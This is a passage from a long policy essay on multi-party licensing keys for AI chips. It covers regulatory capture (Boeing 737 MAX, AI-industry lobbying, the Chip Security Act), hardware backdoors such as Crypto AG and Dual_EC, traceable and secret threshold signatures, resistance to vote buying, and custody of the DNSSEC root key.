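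Neither theory proves that a particular agency is captured, since a rule that pleases an industry may also be a good rule. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a collection edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, Carpenter sets a stricter test, which many accusations meet only in part. Someone alleging capture should say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts were effective enough to have plausibly caused the change.

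### Jobs, fees and advice

Each key-holding state would need officials who understand AI hardware, and most people who do have worked for one of a small number of companies or might like to. Evidence on how such career prospects affect officials' decisions is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But in a 2015 study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Ed deHaan and colleagues found that those who left for private law firms had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because being strict let them demonstrate their skill. The study also found signs of weaker enforcement among some who joined firms in Washington. A more unusual danger for chip keys is that officials in several countries could hope for jobs at the same company, which would give supposedly independent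 holders a shared loyalty.

Money can influence a regulator even when no official is paid off. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews, and in return the agency has agreed to review deadlines, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The agency's staff disputed the data. A licensing body that depended on fees from chipmakers could face similar pressure to approve rulesets quickly.

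Advice is harder to police than jobs or fees. Officials who spend years discussing a technology with the people who build it may come to see its problems as those people do. James Kwak, writing in Carpenter and Moss's collection, calls this cultural capture. Because it requires no payment, bribery laws would not cover it and financial disclosure forms would not reveal it.

### When the firm does the checking

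The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator depends on a firm for technical judgement. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated some checks to manufacturers' employees. From 2009, a unit inside Boeing managed the employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office supervising these roughly 1,500 employees had a few dozen staff. According to a 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

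The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor showed it pointing too high. Boeing originally planned for the software to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. False readings triggered MCAS on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

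Boeing had a commercial reason to make the software look minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. When it settled a criminal charge in 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Congressional investigators also obtained a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of respondents who did checks for the FAA reported undue pressure.

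This evidence meets more of Carpenter's test than most evidence of capture does. The public interest is easy to state, and Boeing's admissions show that it acted deliberately. It is less clear that industry influence produced the delegation, because the FAA lacked staff and members of both parties in Congress wanted faster certification. A law passed weeks before the first crash pushed the agency to delegate still more.

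Regulators in other countries had relied heavily on the FAA's work, so their separate approvals added little protection before the crashes. Key holders who all accepted one agency's analysis of a ruleset would have the same weakness. The regulators' separate legal powers did matter after the crashes, when China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and the European Union followed the next day, both before the FAA. A firm that has captured one country's experts may therefore still fail to control other countries' decisions once a danger is visible, although a bad ruleset might never produce evidence as plain as a crash.

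### AI firms in Washington

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and three colleagues, was an early attempt to study capture in AI policy. They interviewed 17 policy experts about how AI companies influenced the US government and what capture might look like. The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily.

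| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Cultural influence through status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These counts show which channels experts had in mind, not how often companies used them or whether they worked. The sample was small, and the interviews took place before the largest increases in spending.

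POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That was 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC* reports that Nvidia has also moved to set up a political action committee, a fund for campaign donations.

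Lobbying totals differ by source. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reports that those two companies spent a combined $3.17 million in the second quarter and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. POGO's percentages imply about $6.1 million for all three, which would mean Nvidia spent nearly as much as the other two combined. One count may include outside lobbying firms that the other omits. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, similarly could not find $3.7 million of a $10.5 million total from CBS News in the filings.

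None of these figures measures influence over chip licences. The companies lobby on many subjects, and POGO notes that some of them favour more oversight. Their spending shows that they have means and motive, which is only part of Carpenter's third requirement.

### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

The firms' response to the Chip Security Act shows their methods in more detail. The act would require exporters to check that advanced chips stay where they are allowed to be. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (3 March 2026), its president, John Neuffer, opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and argued that rushing them into law could damage trust in American chips. The industry had also objected that some data centres have little or no internet connection, so chips there could not report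 their location. It wanted the standards agency NIST to review the technology with industry experts before Congress required anything.

Nvidia belongs to the association. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act and a former physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately the company could implement the measures. According to Newsroom America, he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

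Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with Foster that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary supporting the Act, adds that developers have demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. A year later the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the tool was meant to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

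The firms know best what their chips can do, which is the kind of private knowledge that Laffont and Tirole describe. But the public and private statements do not strictly contradict each other. The association speaks for many companies besides Nvidia, and a tool that willing customers install is easier to build than one that smugglers cannot defeat.

Rehman compared the Act's text as introduced in May 2025 with the version a House committee passed in March 2026, and found that the deadlines had also become longer.

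| Requirement | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if found appropriate | Commerce "shall" require them | Commerce "may" require them, within two years of the assessment |

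Under the later text, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after the Act passed. The record shows the changes but not their cause. Rehman, who has no legal background, only assumes that industry pressure was responsible. The Commerce Department may have needed more time to write workable rules. Settling the question would require drafts, emails or testimony from the negotiators.

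The industry has not prevailed on the Act as a whole, which was close to passing in early December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that a scandal involving Huang had revived lawmakers' interest in chip controls. That fits the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's finding that business has most influence over issues that few voters follow. Chip firmware updates would usually be such an issue. Companies also had commercial reasons to support the Act. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* reports that six firms that track shipments of sensitive technology signed a letter backing it.

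The same dispute could arise over operating licences. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the licence would be checked before the chip could connect.

### Firms with keys of their own

Aarne and Petrie think some companies could negotiate a vote of their own. A company with a vote would have a say without needing to capture a key-holding body, and its position would at least be public.

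Company votes would also change which blocs could approve or stop a rule. Suppose two American firms, a chipmaker and an AI developer, joined the seven states in the imaginary system. If five of the nine members had to sign, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the Netherlands would need only one of the firms to reach a quorum. If seven had to sign, any three could block, so the United States and the two firms could stop any new rule. The US government might not have to persuade the firms, since it can give orders to companies under its jurisdiction.

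The two firms could also act together against every government. Both would lose money from a limit on large training runs, one in chip sales and the other in delayed products. Because seven signatures are required, they could block such a limit if only one state also refused to sign. Giving firms seats without keys might achieve much of what their votes are meant to. They could still see proposed rules early, test them on real hardware and publish their objections, but they could not block a rule by refusing to sign.

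### Control beneath the quorum

A chipmaker may not need any influence over the key holders. A chip checks signatures against the public keys stored in its memory, and in Aarne and Petrie's design the manufacturer puts those keys there. A dishonest manufacturer could add its own key or reduce the number of signatures the chip requires. Whoever writes the firmware could include a hidden command that skips the signature check. The honest holders would probably notice nothing, because the chips would still accept their signatures.

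Aarne and Petrie propose several layers of inspection. Manufacturing machines could require permission from an international body before making a different design. Each major bloc could keep an observer in the factory. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and random allocation would stop a buyer from collecting a compromised batch. Inspectors would also examine about one in a thousand finished devices much more thoroughly.

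If inspectors select each device with probability p, the chance that they select at least one of n compromised devices is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The results below use p = 0.001.

| Compromised devices | Chance that inspectors select at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Sampling therefore works well against a plan to train a large model on thousands of altered chips, but badly against a thief copying an existing model out of the system, which Aarne and Petrie say may require only one compromised device. Inspectors could also select an altered device and miss the alteration, since the most expensive imaging might cover only part of the sample. If they compare a chip with its approved design, they would miss a weakness in the design itself.

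#### Crypto AG

Governments have bought secretly weakened security equipment before. Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the American CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company and arranged for many of its machines to use encryption they could break. Guarding their own keys did not protect customers, because the flaw was in how the machines used those keys. Most of the company's employees did not know who owned it. In 1977 it dismissed an engineer who had apparently repaired weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued the operation until 2018. Journalists revealed the full story in 2020.

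States controlled Crypto AG, so it is not an example of a supplier capturing a regulator. But a chipmaker that wanted to evade the rules would have the same opportunity, as would the government that could give it orders. The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines. Rivals of a chip supplier's home state would probably be as suspicious, and might refuse to join a system whose hardware they could not examine.

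#### Dual_EC

A weakness can also enter through a public standard. In 2006 NIST published a standard for generating random numbers that included a method called Dual_EC, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. The method uses two fixed points on a curve, P and Q. A computer can easily multiply a point by a whole number but cannot practically recover the number from the result.

At each step the generator computes a secret number r. It releases most of the point rQ as its random output and uses rP to produce its next secret. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed why the choice of P and Q mattered. Anyone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can multiply the released point by d to get d × rQ = rP, which reveals the next secret and all later output. The generator withholds 16 bits of each point, but an attacker can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

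Whoever chose P and Q could have known d. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew it, but documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion, and NIST dropped the method the next year. By then companies had built it into products. In 2015 Juniper Networks discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that an intruder had replaced Q with another point, apparently taking over a back door that a government may have created.

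An attacker who could predict the random numbers used in signing could work out the private key. In the Schnorr example earlier, the signature was 4, the combined random number was 12 and c was 2. Subtracting 12 from 4 gives −8, which is 3 modulo 11. The private key is the number that gives 3 modulo 11 when doubled, which is 7, since 2 × 7 = 14. The same calculation on one holder's partial signature would reveal that holder's share. If every signing device followed the same weakened standard, an attacker could obtain the whole key even if all seven holders kept their devices locked away.

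#### Two makers that distrust each other

Aarne and Petrie think that detailed international review, or a new design by states that distrust each other, would make such back doors much harder to hide. They also suggest passing all data through two guarantee processors, one from each of two rival blocs, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They hope this would add little to the cost of a chip, perhaps raising the overhead from 5% to 10%. A manufacturer in one bloc could then no longer secretly permit a forbidden computation. But it could still make its own processor produce a different output, so either bloc might gain a way to shut down the other's chips. The mechanism that compares the outputs would also need an enclosure that both blocs trusted.

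### Why not keep the firms out?

Key holders can't write sensible rules without industry expertise. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that ending the delegation of certification work to manufacturers would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Commercial flying had also become much safer during decades of delegation, so the Boeing case is stronger evidence against poor supervision than against delegation in general. Key holders for AI chips would depend on industry even more than the FAA does, because so few firms know how to make the chips.

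Firms may also protect chip owners from governments. Gomes cites warnings that states could use hardware controls to suppress commercial competitors or shut down legitimate research. Nvidia publicly opposes such powers, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes its slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A company that sells to all sides has a good reason to expose a ruleset that would cripple one customer. But because its interest is in sales, it might object just as strongly to a rule that prevented a catastrophe, and it would have less reason to defend owners who bought from a competitor.

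These arguments support listening to firms but not relying on them alone. Even if key holders heard from companies on both sides, as Congress did from the chipmakers and the shipment trackers, they might still need someone of their own to judge who was right.

### Reducing the opportunity for capture

An independent technical staff would address the dependence that Laffont and Tirole describe. After the Dual_EC affair, an outside committee advised NIST to build its own cryptographic expertise so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. A chip-licensing body would have to compete with some of the richest companies in the world for people who can read firmware and take processors apart. Sharing one staff among all seven holders would be cheaper, but a firm would then need to capture only that staff. If each state kept its own experts, a firm would have to get a bad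 ruleset past at least five separate groups. As a compromise, the holders might share a laboratory for expensive tests and each employ a few people to question its results.

The body's income should not depend on pleasing the firms. States could fix the levy on each chip for several years and collect it themselves, so that no company could threaten to withhold payment. Revenue would still rise with chip sales, which might make the body reluctant to restrict sales. Government contributions would avoid that problem but would let a large contributor put pressure on the body.

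Cooling-off periods, which bar officials from working for the industry for some time after they leave, reduce the value of a promised job. They don't change the habits of mind that officials bring from earlier industry jobs. A long ban could also deter the engineers whom the body most needs from joining, unless the body paid them during the ban. The rule would have to apply in every key-holding state, because where one state's veto can block a restriction, a firm needs to win over only the state with the laxest rule.

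Gomes proposes further safeguards against misuse of hardware controls, including tamper-evident records of every licence and enforcement action. Civil society organisations would hold formal seats and could inspect those records and challenge decisions. These safeguards would help most against quiet favours to a firm, since outsiders could compare how the body treated different companies. Gomes also proposes that rules expire unless the authorities renew them. This would end outdated favours but give firms regular chances to weaken good rules.

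## Making signatures traceable or secret

If the record of who signed each ruleset were public, other states would know whom to blame for a bad one, but a buyer would also know whom to pay and a coercer whom to punish. Dal Bó's cheap bribes, which the buyer pays in full only for a decisive signature, depend on the buyer seeing who signed. The UN Security Council votes openly, and the extra American aid to its elected members went to those that voted with the United States every time. A donor could not have matched its aid to votes so closely under a secret ballot.

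A vote buyer may also prefer a secret ballot if it trusts the voters it has bribed, because nobody else can hold them to account for their votes. Japan, which critics accused of buying votes at the International Whaling Commission, asked the Commission to adopt secret ballots, arguing that opponents of whaling intimidated small states. The members narrowly refused in 2006.

### What a signature gives away

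Whether approvers can be identified depends partly on the type of signature. In Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode, the chip counts separate signatures, each made with a different approver's key, so anyone with a copy of the update can see who approved it. Many shared Bitcoin wallets work the same way.

A threshold signature usually hides which holders signed. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, holders 1 and 3 chose the random numbers 4 and 8 and produced the signature 4. Suppose holders 1 and 2 had signed instead and had both chosen 6. The combined random number would still be 12, so c would still be 2. Their weights are 2 and 10, so holder 1 would publish 6 + 2·2·10 and holder 2 would publish 6 + 2·10·2. Both equal 46, which is 2 modulo 11, so they add up to the same signature, 4. Either pair could have made it, so the signature does not identify the signers.

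Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* that adding a list of signers to the message would not help trace them, because a dishonest quorum could list somebody else.

Boneh and Komlo (2022), in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, offer a compromise between traceability and secrecy. The holders first make a signature that names them. A combiner, the party that assembles their contributions, encrypts it so that only someone with a secret tracing key can read it. The combiner attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted text contains a valid signature from enough holders. A chip can check the proof without learning who signed. No group of conspiring holders, however large, can make a signature that traces to someone outside the group.

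The combiner also knows who signed, but Boneh and Komlo advise against relying on its records, since a dishonest quorum could persuade it to keep none. Their scheme puts the evidence of who signed in the signature itself.

This requires more work from the chip. With seven holders, one version of the signature has about 30 components, compared with two in an ordinary Schnorr signature. Petrie's small licence circuit would probably have to be much larger to check it, though a guarantee processor might be able to.

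### Who would hold the tracing key

If the tracing key in Boneh and Komlo's scheme is public, anyone can identify the signers, and if all its holders destroy it, the signers stay secret permanently. Between these extremes, one trusted party could hold the key, or several could share it.

The signing key holders are a poor choice to hold the tracing key. Suppose seven states share both keys, and five must sign. If five of them sign a corrupt ruleset, they will refuse to trace it, so the other two must be able to do so alone. But if any two holders can trace a signature, a state that is buying signatures needs only one ally to check that the sellers delivered. In general, if k of n holders must sign, the holders outside a dishonest quorum can trace it only if the tracing threshold is at most n − k.

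Separate custodians, such as judges from several countries, would avoid this conflict but would be another group to bribe. They could also trace signatures for a buyer without anyone noticing, because decrypting a copy leaves the original unchanged. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* criticises Boneh and Komlo's scheme for placing no restraints on tracing, and adds hidden witnesses to the process. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) instead divides both combining and tracing among several parties. Both approaches make secret tracing harder but still need enough honest people to guard the key.

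### Catching a holder that sells its share

Tracing a signature does not reveal that a holder has sold its share of the key. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) addresses that problem. In its example, Alice divides a secret among several servers, and a collector offers each server $100 for its share. The collector supplies a program that disguises each share and removes anything that might identify the seller. With Shamir's method, Alice could never prove in court who had sold, because she created all the shares and could have forged the evidence.

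To fix this, they build each share from two parts. One contains a secret that only the server knows, which prevents Alice from framing the server. The other hides a secret that only Alice knows, which lets her trace a sale. To trace it, she needs the disguising programs, the data that the servers submitted and the collector's program for reconstructing the secret. She might get these if the police arrest the collector, or if the collector was secretly working for her.

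Later work covers more kinds of sale. *Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024) covers cases where a group too small to recover the secret offers its shares to others. Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025), in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, extend tracing to more complicated rules about who may recover the secret. These might include a rule that the quorum contain members of two rival alliances. Farràs and Guiot (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*, note that a second team independently extended tracing in the same way.

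The 2021 scheme does not cover two kinds of collusion. Enough holders can pool their shares among themselves without a collector, or holders can use multi-party computation to recover the secret together without showing anyone their shares. The scheme also relies on a dealer like Alice, but chip key holders who distrust one another would want to create the key without a dealer. A corrupt holder can also keep its share and sell signatures instead.

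### Giving colluders evidence against each other

*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme for catching holders who collude through joint computation. The scheme makes recovering any part of the secret early require a very large number of hashes, which are calculations that scramble data. One computer can do these quickly, but the scheme assumes that several computers whose owners distrust each other cannot do so many jointly without revealing their inputs. At least one colluder therefore has to do the work on its own machine, and the record of that work contains proof of another holder's guilt. A judge, perhaps a program on a blockchain, can then confiscate the guilty holder's deposit. Nobody can produce such a proof against an honest holder.

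The threat works only among colluders who might betray each other. A party that controls k shares needs no partner and leaves no evidence with anyone else. The same is true of a group of k holders who trust one another completely. With a threshold of four, the four allies in the seven-key system could sign on their own and escape the threat. With a threshold of five, they would need an outsider, who might inform on them.

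Only one of the colluders may also end up with the evidence. Dziembowski and colleagues give the example of colluders who send all their data to a leader, so that only the leader can inform on the others. If the United States and Brazil colluded and the United States did the computing, only the United States could expose its partner.

Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) strengthened the scheme to cover colluders helped by a third party they all trust. Both versions protect a secret, such as a sealed bid, that nobody should recover before an agreed time or event. But a licensing key is in constant use, and its holders can misuse it without assembling it. Snitching might be better suited to the emergency key described earlier, since nobody should touch that key in normal times.

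### Votes that nobody can prove

Researchers on electronic voting have studied the opposite problem of how to stop people from proving what they did. Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994), in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, observed that earlier protocols let voters keep a receipt that could prove their vote to others. In a polling booth, a voter can take a bribe and then vote differently, because the buyer cannot check. A system that offers the same protection is called receipt-free. This is hard to achieve, and other researchers later showed that Tuinstra and Benaloh's scheme was not receipt-free.

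*Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) describes three attacks that receipt-freeness alone does not prevent. A coercer can make someone submit a random ballot, force them to abstain, or take their secret key and vote in their place. The paper proposes that the voter hand over a fake credential and later vote with the real one. The coercer can't tell that the credential is fake, because the authorities compare encrypted credentials with an encrypted list and discard the fake votes without learning whose they were. An attacker can see how many ballots had bad credentials, but not who cast them.

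Keeping signers' identities secret protects them only when there are many holders, and seven states are too few. If all seven must sign, a valid signature proves that every state took part. Suppose instead that five signatures are enough, and the United States refuses to sign a ruleset and threatens India and Brazil to make them refuse too. Only four other holders remain, so if a valid signature appears anyway, at least one of the two disobeyed. The United States can then punish both, even if it can't tell which of them signed.

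Holders would also find it hard to fool a coercer with a fake key share. Many threshold schemes publish a number for each holder that the others use to check its partial signatures, and a coercer could test a surrendered share against it. Boneh and Komlo add that signers may be able to use their random numbers to recognise a signature they helped to make. They suggest that the combiner could disguise the signature to prevent this, but leave the details to future work.

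#### Hardware that proves a vote

Even if a voting system gives voters no proof of how they voted, a voter can create it with trusted hardware. In 2018 Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels described a "Dark DAO", a secret vote-buying cartel. (A DAO is an organisation whose members vote through a blockchain.) Each seller keeps their voting key inside a sealed part of a processor, which runs a program that votes only as the buyer instructs. The processor can prove to the buyer that it is running that program, so the buyer can pay without trusting the seller. Outsiders may not know that the cartel exists or how many votes it controls.

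Juels and others later proposed a defence called complete knowledge, in which voters prove that they can use their keys without restriction. One way to prove this is to show that the sealed processor would release the key to its owner on request. That conflicts with Aarne and Petrie's plan for signing devices that never release their keys. The serial numbers in a device's records expose a state that signs two rulesets, but a briber could also use them to confirm that the state signed the right one, so a key-holding body would have to decide who could read them.

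### Recording what was signed

A public log could reveal what the holders had signed without naming them. Web browsers already rely on similar logs. In 2018 Google's Chrome began to reject new website certificates unless they came with evidence that public logs would include them. This lets a website's owner discover certificates issued to an impostor.

If chips likewise accepted a licence or an extension only with a signed receipt from the log, holders could not secretly extend an old ruleset. The log would also make it easier to show that missing chips had no licence, because an unlogged licence would not work. To protect trade secrets, the log could contain a hash of each licence instead of its full text.

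The log's operator could defeat this by signing a receipt and then hiding the entry, or by showing different versions of the log to different inspectors. Chips in a sealed data centre could not detect either deception. Several operators from rival states could countersign each receipt, but they would form another quorum that someone might corrupt. A log also does not stop a bad ruleset that the holders are willing to sign in public.

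Naming the supporters of each decision would bring back the danger of bribery. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes licences that let an AI agent run for a limited period if enough of the people it affects contribute money in its favour. Later contributors can see all earlier contributions, and presumably a buyer of support could too. The model leaves resistance to collusion to other systems. The paper calls custody of the licence-signing key "a first-class trust assumption, not an implementation detail".

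### Renewing the shares

Regularly renewing the key shares stops a thief from gradually collecting a quorum of them (see the section on coercion), but it is hard to combine with open signing. If each holder signs with its own key and the chip stores the matching public keys, no holder can change its key without changing the chip. Boneh, Partap and Rotem solve this with two layers of keys. All n holders share a permanent key, and they can renew their shares of it. They use this key to approve a new set of individual keys for each period, and any k holders then sign with their individual keys.

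Every holder must approve the fresh keys, so one absent or hostile state could prevent renewal. The previous keys would keep working, but the shares would not be renewed. Renewal also doesn't help once someone obtains a full quorum's keys in a single period. They can sign with those keys for ever, because the chip cannot determine when a signature was made. Boneh and colleagues suggest that renewal could have made the Ronin theft harder, but that seems doubtful because Sky Mavis's systems gave the attackers access to all five signatures at once. If a holder willingly sells its share, renewal only forces the buyer to come back for the new one.

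### When no court can punish the signer

Traceable sharing produces evidence for a court, but no court could easily punish the United States or China for misusing a key. The other holders could not always punish a state through the licensing system either. If five of seven holders sign a corrupt ruleset, the two left out cannot block the five's next licences, because blocking takes three holders. They would have to use tariffs, publicity or their own chip supplies. Tracing would show them whom to target, but a weak state may still be unable to respond.

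Confiscating a deposit might not need a court, but as with slashing, a state may be willing to lose the money to cripple a rival. It may care more about its reputation. Dziembowski and colleagues suggest that their proofs could go on a public noticeboard where every party can check them. A state that wanted to join other agreements would then have something to lose, though this would probably matter less to it if it expected to win the race for advanced AI.

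The measures that change what a chip accepts are more reliable against states. A chip that requires a log receipt rejects a secret extension no matter who signed it, and renewing the shares makes stolen ones useless to a thief who never obtains a full quorum of them in a single period. Both protections depend on the hardware staying secure, and neither restrains a quorum that acts openly.

Rewards for informers could also work without a court, because they can go to individuals. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. An official who bears only a tiny part of a country's losses is cheap to bribe, and may also expose a scheme that benefits the country in return for a modest reward. Dziembowski and colleagues suggest paying informers part of the guilty holders' deposits. The reward should be smaller than the deposit,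 or two partners could profit by staging a betrayal and splitting the proceeds. An official who informs would still risk prison for revealing state secrets, so a credible offer would have to include a safe place to live. The offer would be least persuasive in states that can detain the official's family.

### Open, secret and delayed signing compared

The seven-key system can be used to test three arrangements, each requiring five signatures. Under open signing, everyone sees immediately who signed. Under secret signing, nobody ever finds out who signed. Under delayed disclosure, custodians publish the tracing key after a year.

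In the earlier example, an outside buyer obtained a harmful ruleset for $7 million by promising each holder $101 million for a decisive signature and $1 million for any other. That offer works when signing is open, but secret signing raises the price to $505 million because the buyer has to compensate five holders in full.

Delaying the release of the names protects much less than keeping them secret, because the buyer can promise to pay when the names come out. If the holders fully trust the promise and don't mind waiting, the price is still $7 million. If they think the buyer is only 50% likely to pay, the buyer must double both offers, to $202 million and $2 million, and the bill rises to $14 million. Even at 10%, the bill is $70 million, provided the holders believe the buyer could afford the larger sums.

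Suppose that the four allies and Brazil sign a ruleset that slows Chinese chips, while China and India refuse. Under open signing, China knows which five states to retaliate against. Under secret signing, it knows that five of the other six signed, but Brazil and India can each claim to be the one that refused. If China believes India, it knows that the other five signed. With a threshold of six, China would know that all six of the others had signed, because the ruleset could not have passed otherwise.

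Delayed disclosure deters the bloc only if its members care enough about the future. If each government gains $20 billion from the ruleset and expects retaliation to cost it $25 billion a year later, it holds back only if it values next year's dollar at 80 cents or more today. A government that expects to lose office before then may value it at less. The five could also finish a decisive training run before China learned the signers' names.

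| Arrangement | Cost of bribing the holders | What China learns about the bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Open signing | $7 million | All five names at once |
| Secret signing | $505 million | That five of the other six signed |
| Disclosure after a year | $7 million if holders fully trust the buyer, $14 million at even odds | All five names, a year late |

The $505 million figure assumes that the secrecy holds. A buyer that is also a key holder might see who takes part in the signing, and any holder could use trusted hardware to prove what it did. Either would bring the price back towards $7 million without revealing anything to China. Delayed disclosure has a similar weakness. A buyer could bribe the custodians for early access to the tracing key and pay the signers immediately, while China would still have to wait the full year.

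## How existing joint-custody arrangements choose holders and thresholds

A few institutions have had to decide who should share control of something valuable and how many holders must act together. The nearest equivalent to a shared chip key is the internet's root signing key, which volunteers from around the world help to guard. In 2025 an association of cryptographers lost the result of its election because one of three key holders misplaced a key. Two other cases involved governments: a nuclear fleet that NATO members planned in the 1960s but never built, and a reserve of uranium fuel in Kazakhstan.

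### Who can use the internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Since 2010 a system of signatures called DNSSEC has let computers check whether anyone has altered the answers they receive. The root key signs a second key, which signs the list of top-level domains such as .com and .jp, and a chain of further signatures continues to the domains below them.

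PTI, an affiliate of ICANN (the non-profit body that coordinates internet names), keeps the root key. Verisign, an American company, keeps the second key. PTI stores the root key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. Each site has its own seven "crypto officers", volunteers from outside PTI, ICANN and Verisign. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), three of the seven must take part before anyone can activate a device. (IANA is the name under which PTI does this work.)

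Each officer carries the key to a safe deposit box at the site, not a share of the root key. The box contains a smart card that helps unlock the device. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), opening the box also requires a guard key, which a staff member holds. All the cards have the same published PIN, 11223344, so security depends on who has the cards.

Reaching and activating a device takes at least seven people: three officers, a ceremony administrator, an internal witness, and two controllers who each know the combination of one safe. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) estimates that if 5% of people in these roles are dishonest, the chance of finding enough dishonest people is less than one in a million. With two people available for each staff role, the chance is about one in three million.

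That calculation assumes everyone acts independently, but the four insiders work for PTI or ICANN. If their employer ordered them all to cooperate, the seven officers would be the only remaining safeguard, and the chance that at least three of them are dishonest is about 1 in 270. The Clipper chip's two escrow agents had the same weakness, since both answered to the president.

Recovery after a disaster has a higher threshold. Another seven volunteers each keep a share of the key that encrypts the backups, and five must combine their shares to rebuild it. They store the shares themselves, often in bank vaults, and prove once a year that they still have them. Even all seven together would still need the backups, which PTI keeps in its own safes.

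Three of these seven volunteers can block a recovery. Blocking ordinary use takes ten officers, five at each site, because either site can do the signing and no officer serves both.

### Choosing and watching the volunteers

PTI chooses the volunteers from people who submit a statement of interest. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* calls for integrity, some understanding of the DNS, and as much cultural and geographic diversity as possible. The volunteers receive no salary, though PTI offers to cover travel costs and provide a stipend. It can dismiss an officer who attends no ceremony for a year, and can retire one after five years. It replaces at most one long-serving officer per ceremony, so that experienced people remain.

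IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 current holders from 17 countries. They include a Chinese engineer who has held a recovery share since 2010. A Russian was a crypto officer until 2023. Holders serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments.

Officers and staff meet about four times a year. At each ceremony Verisign supplies its keys for the next quarter, and the participants check that nobody has substituted different keys, for instance by having a Verisign representative read out a hash of the request. The officers' cards activate the device, which produces nine overlapping signatures, each valid for 21 days. Staff then switch it off. An internal witness attests that everyone followed the script, and outside witnesses and auditors may watch. IANA posts the scripts, logs and photographs on its page *DNSSEC Information*, where anyone can check them.

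### What stays with the operator

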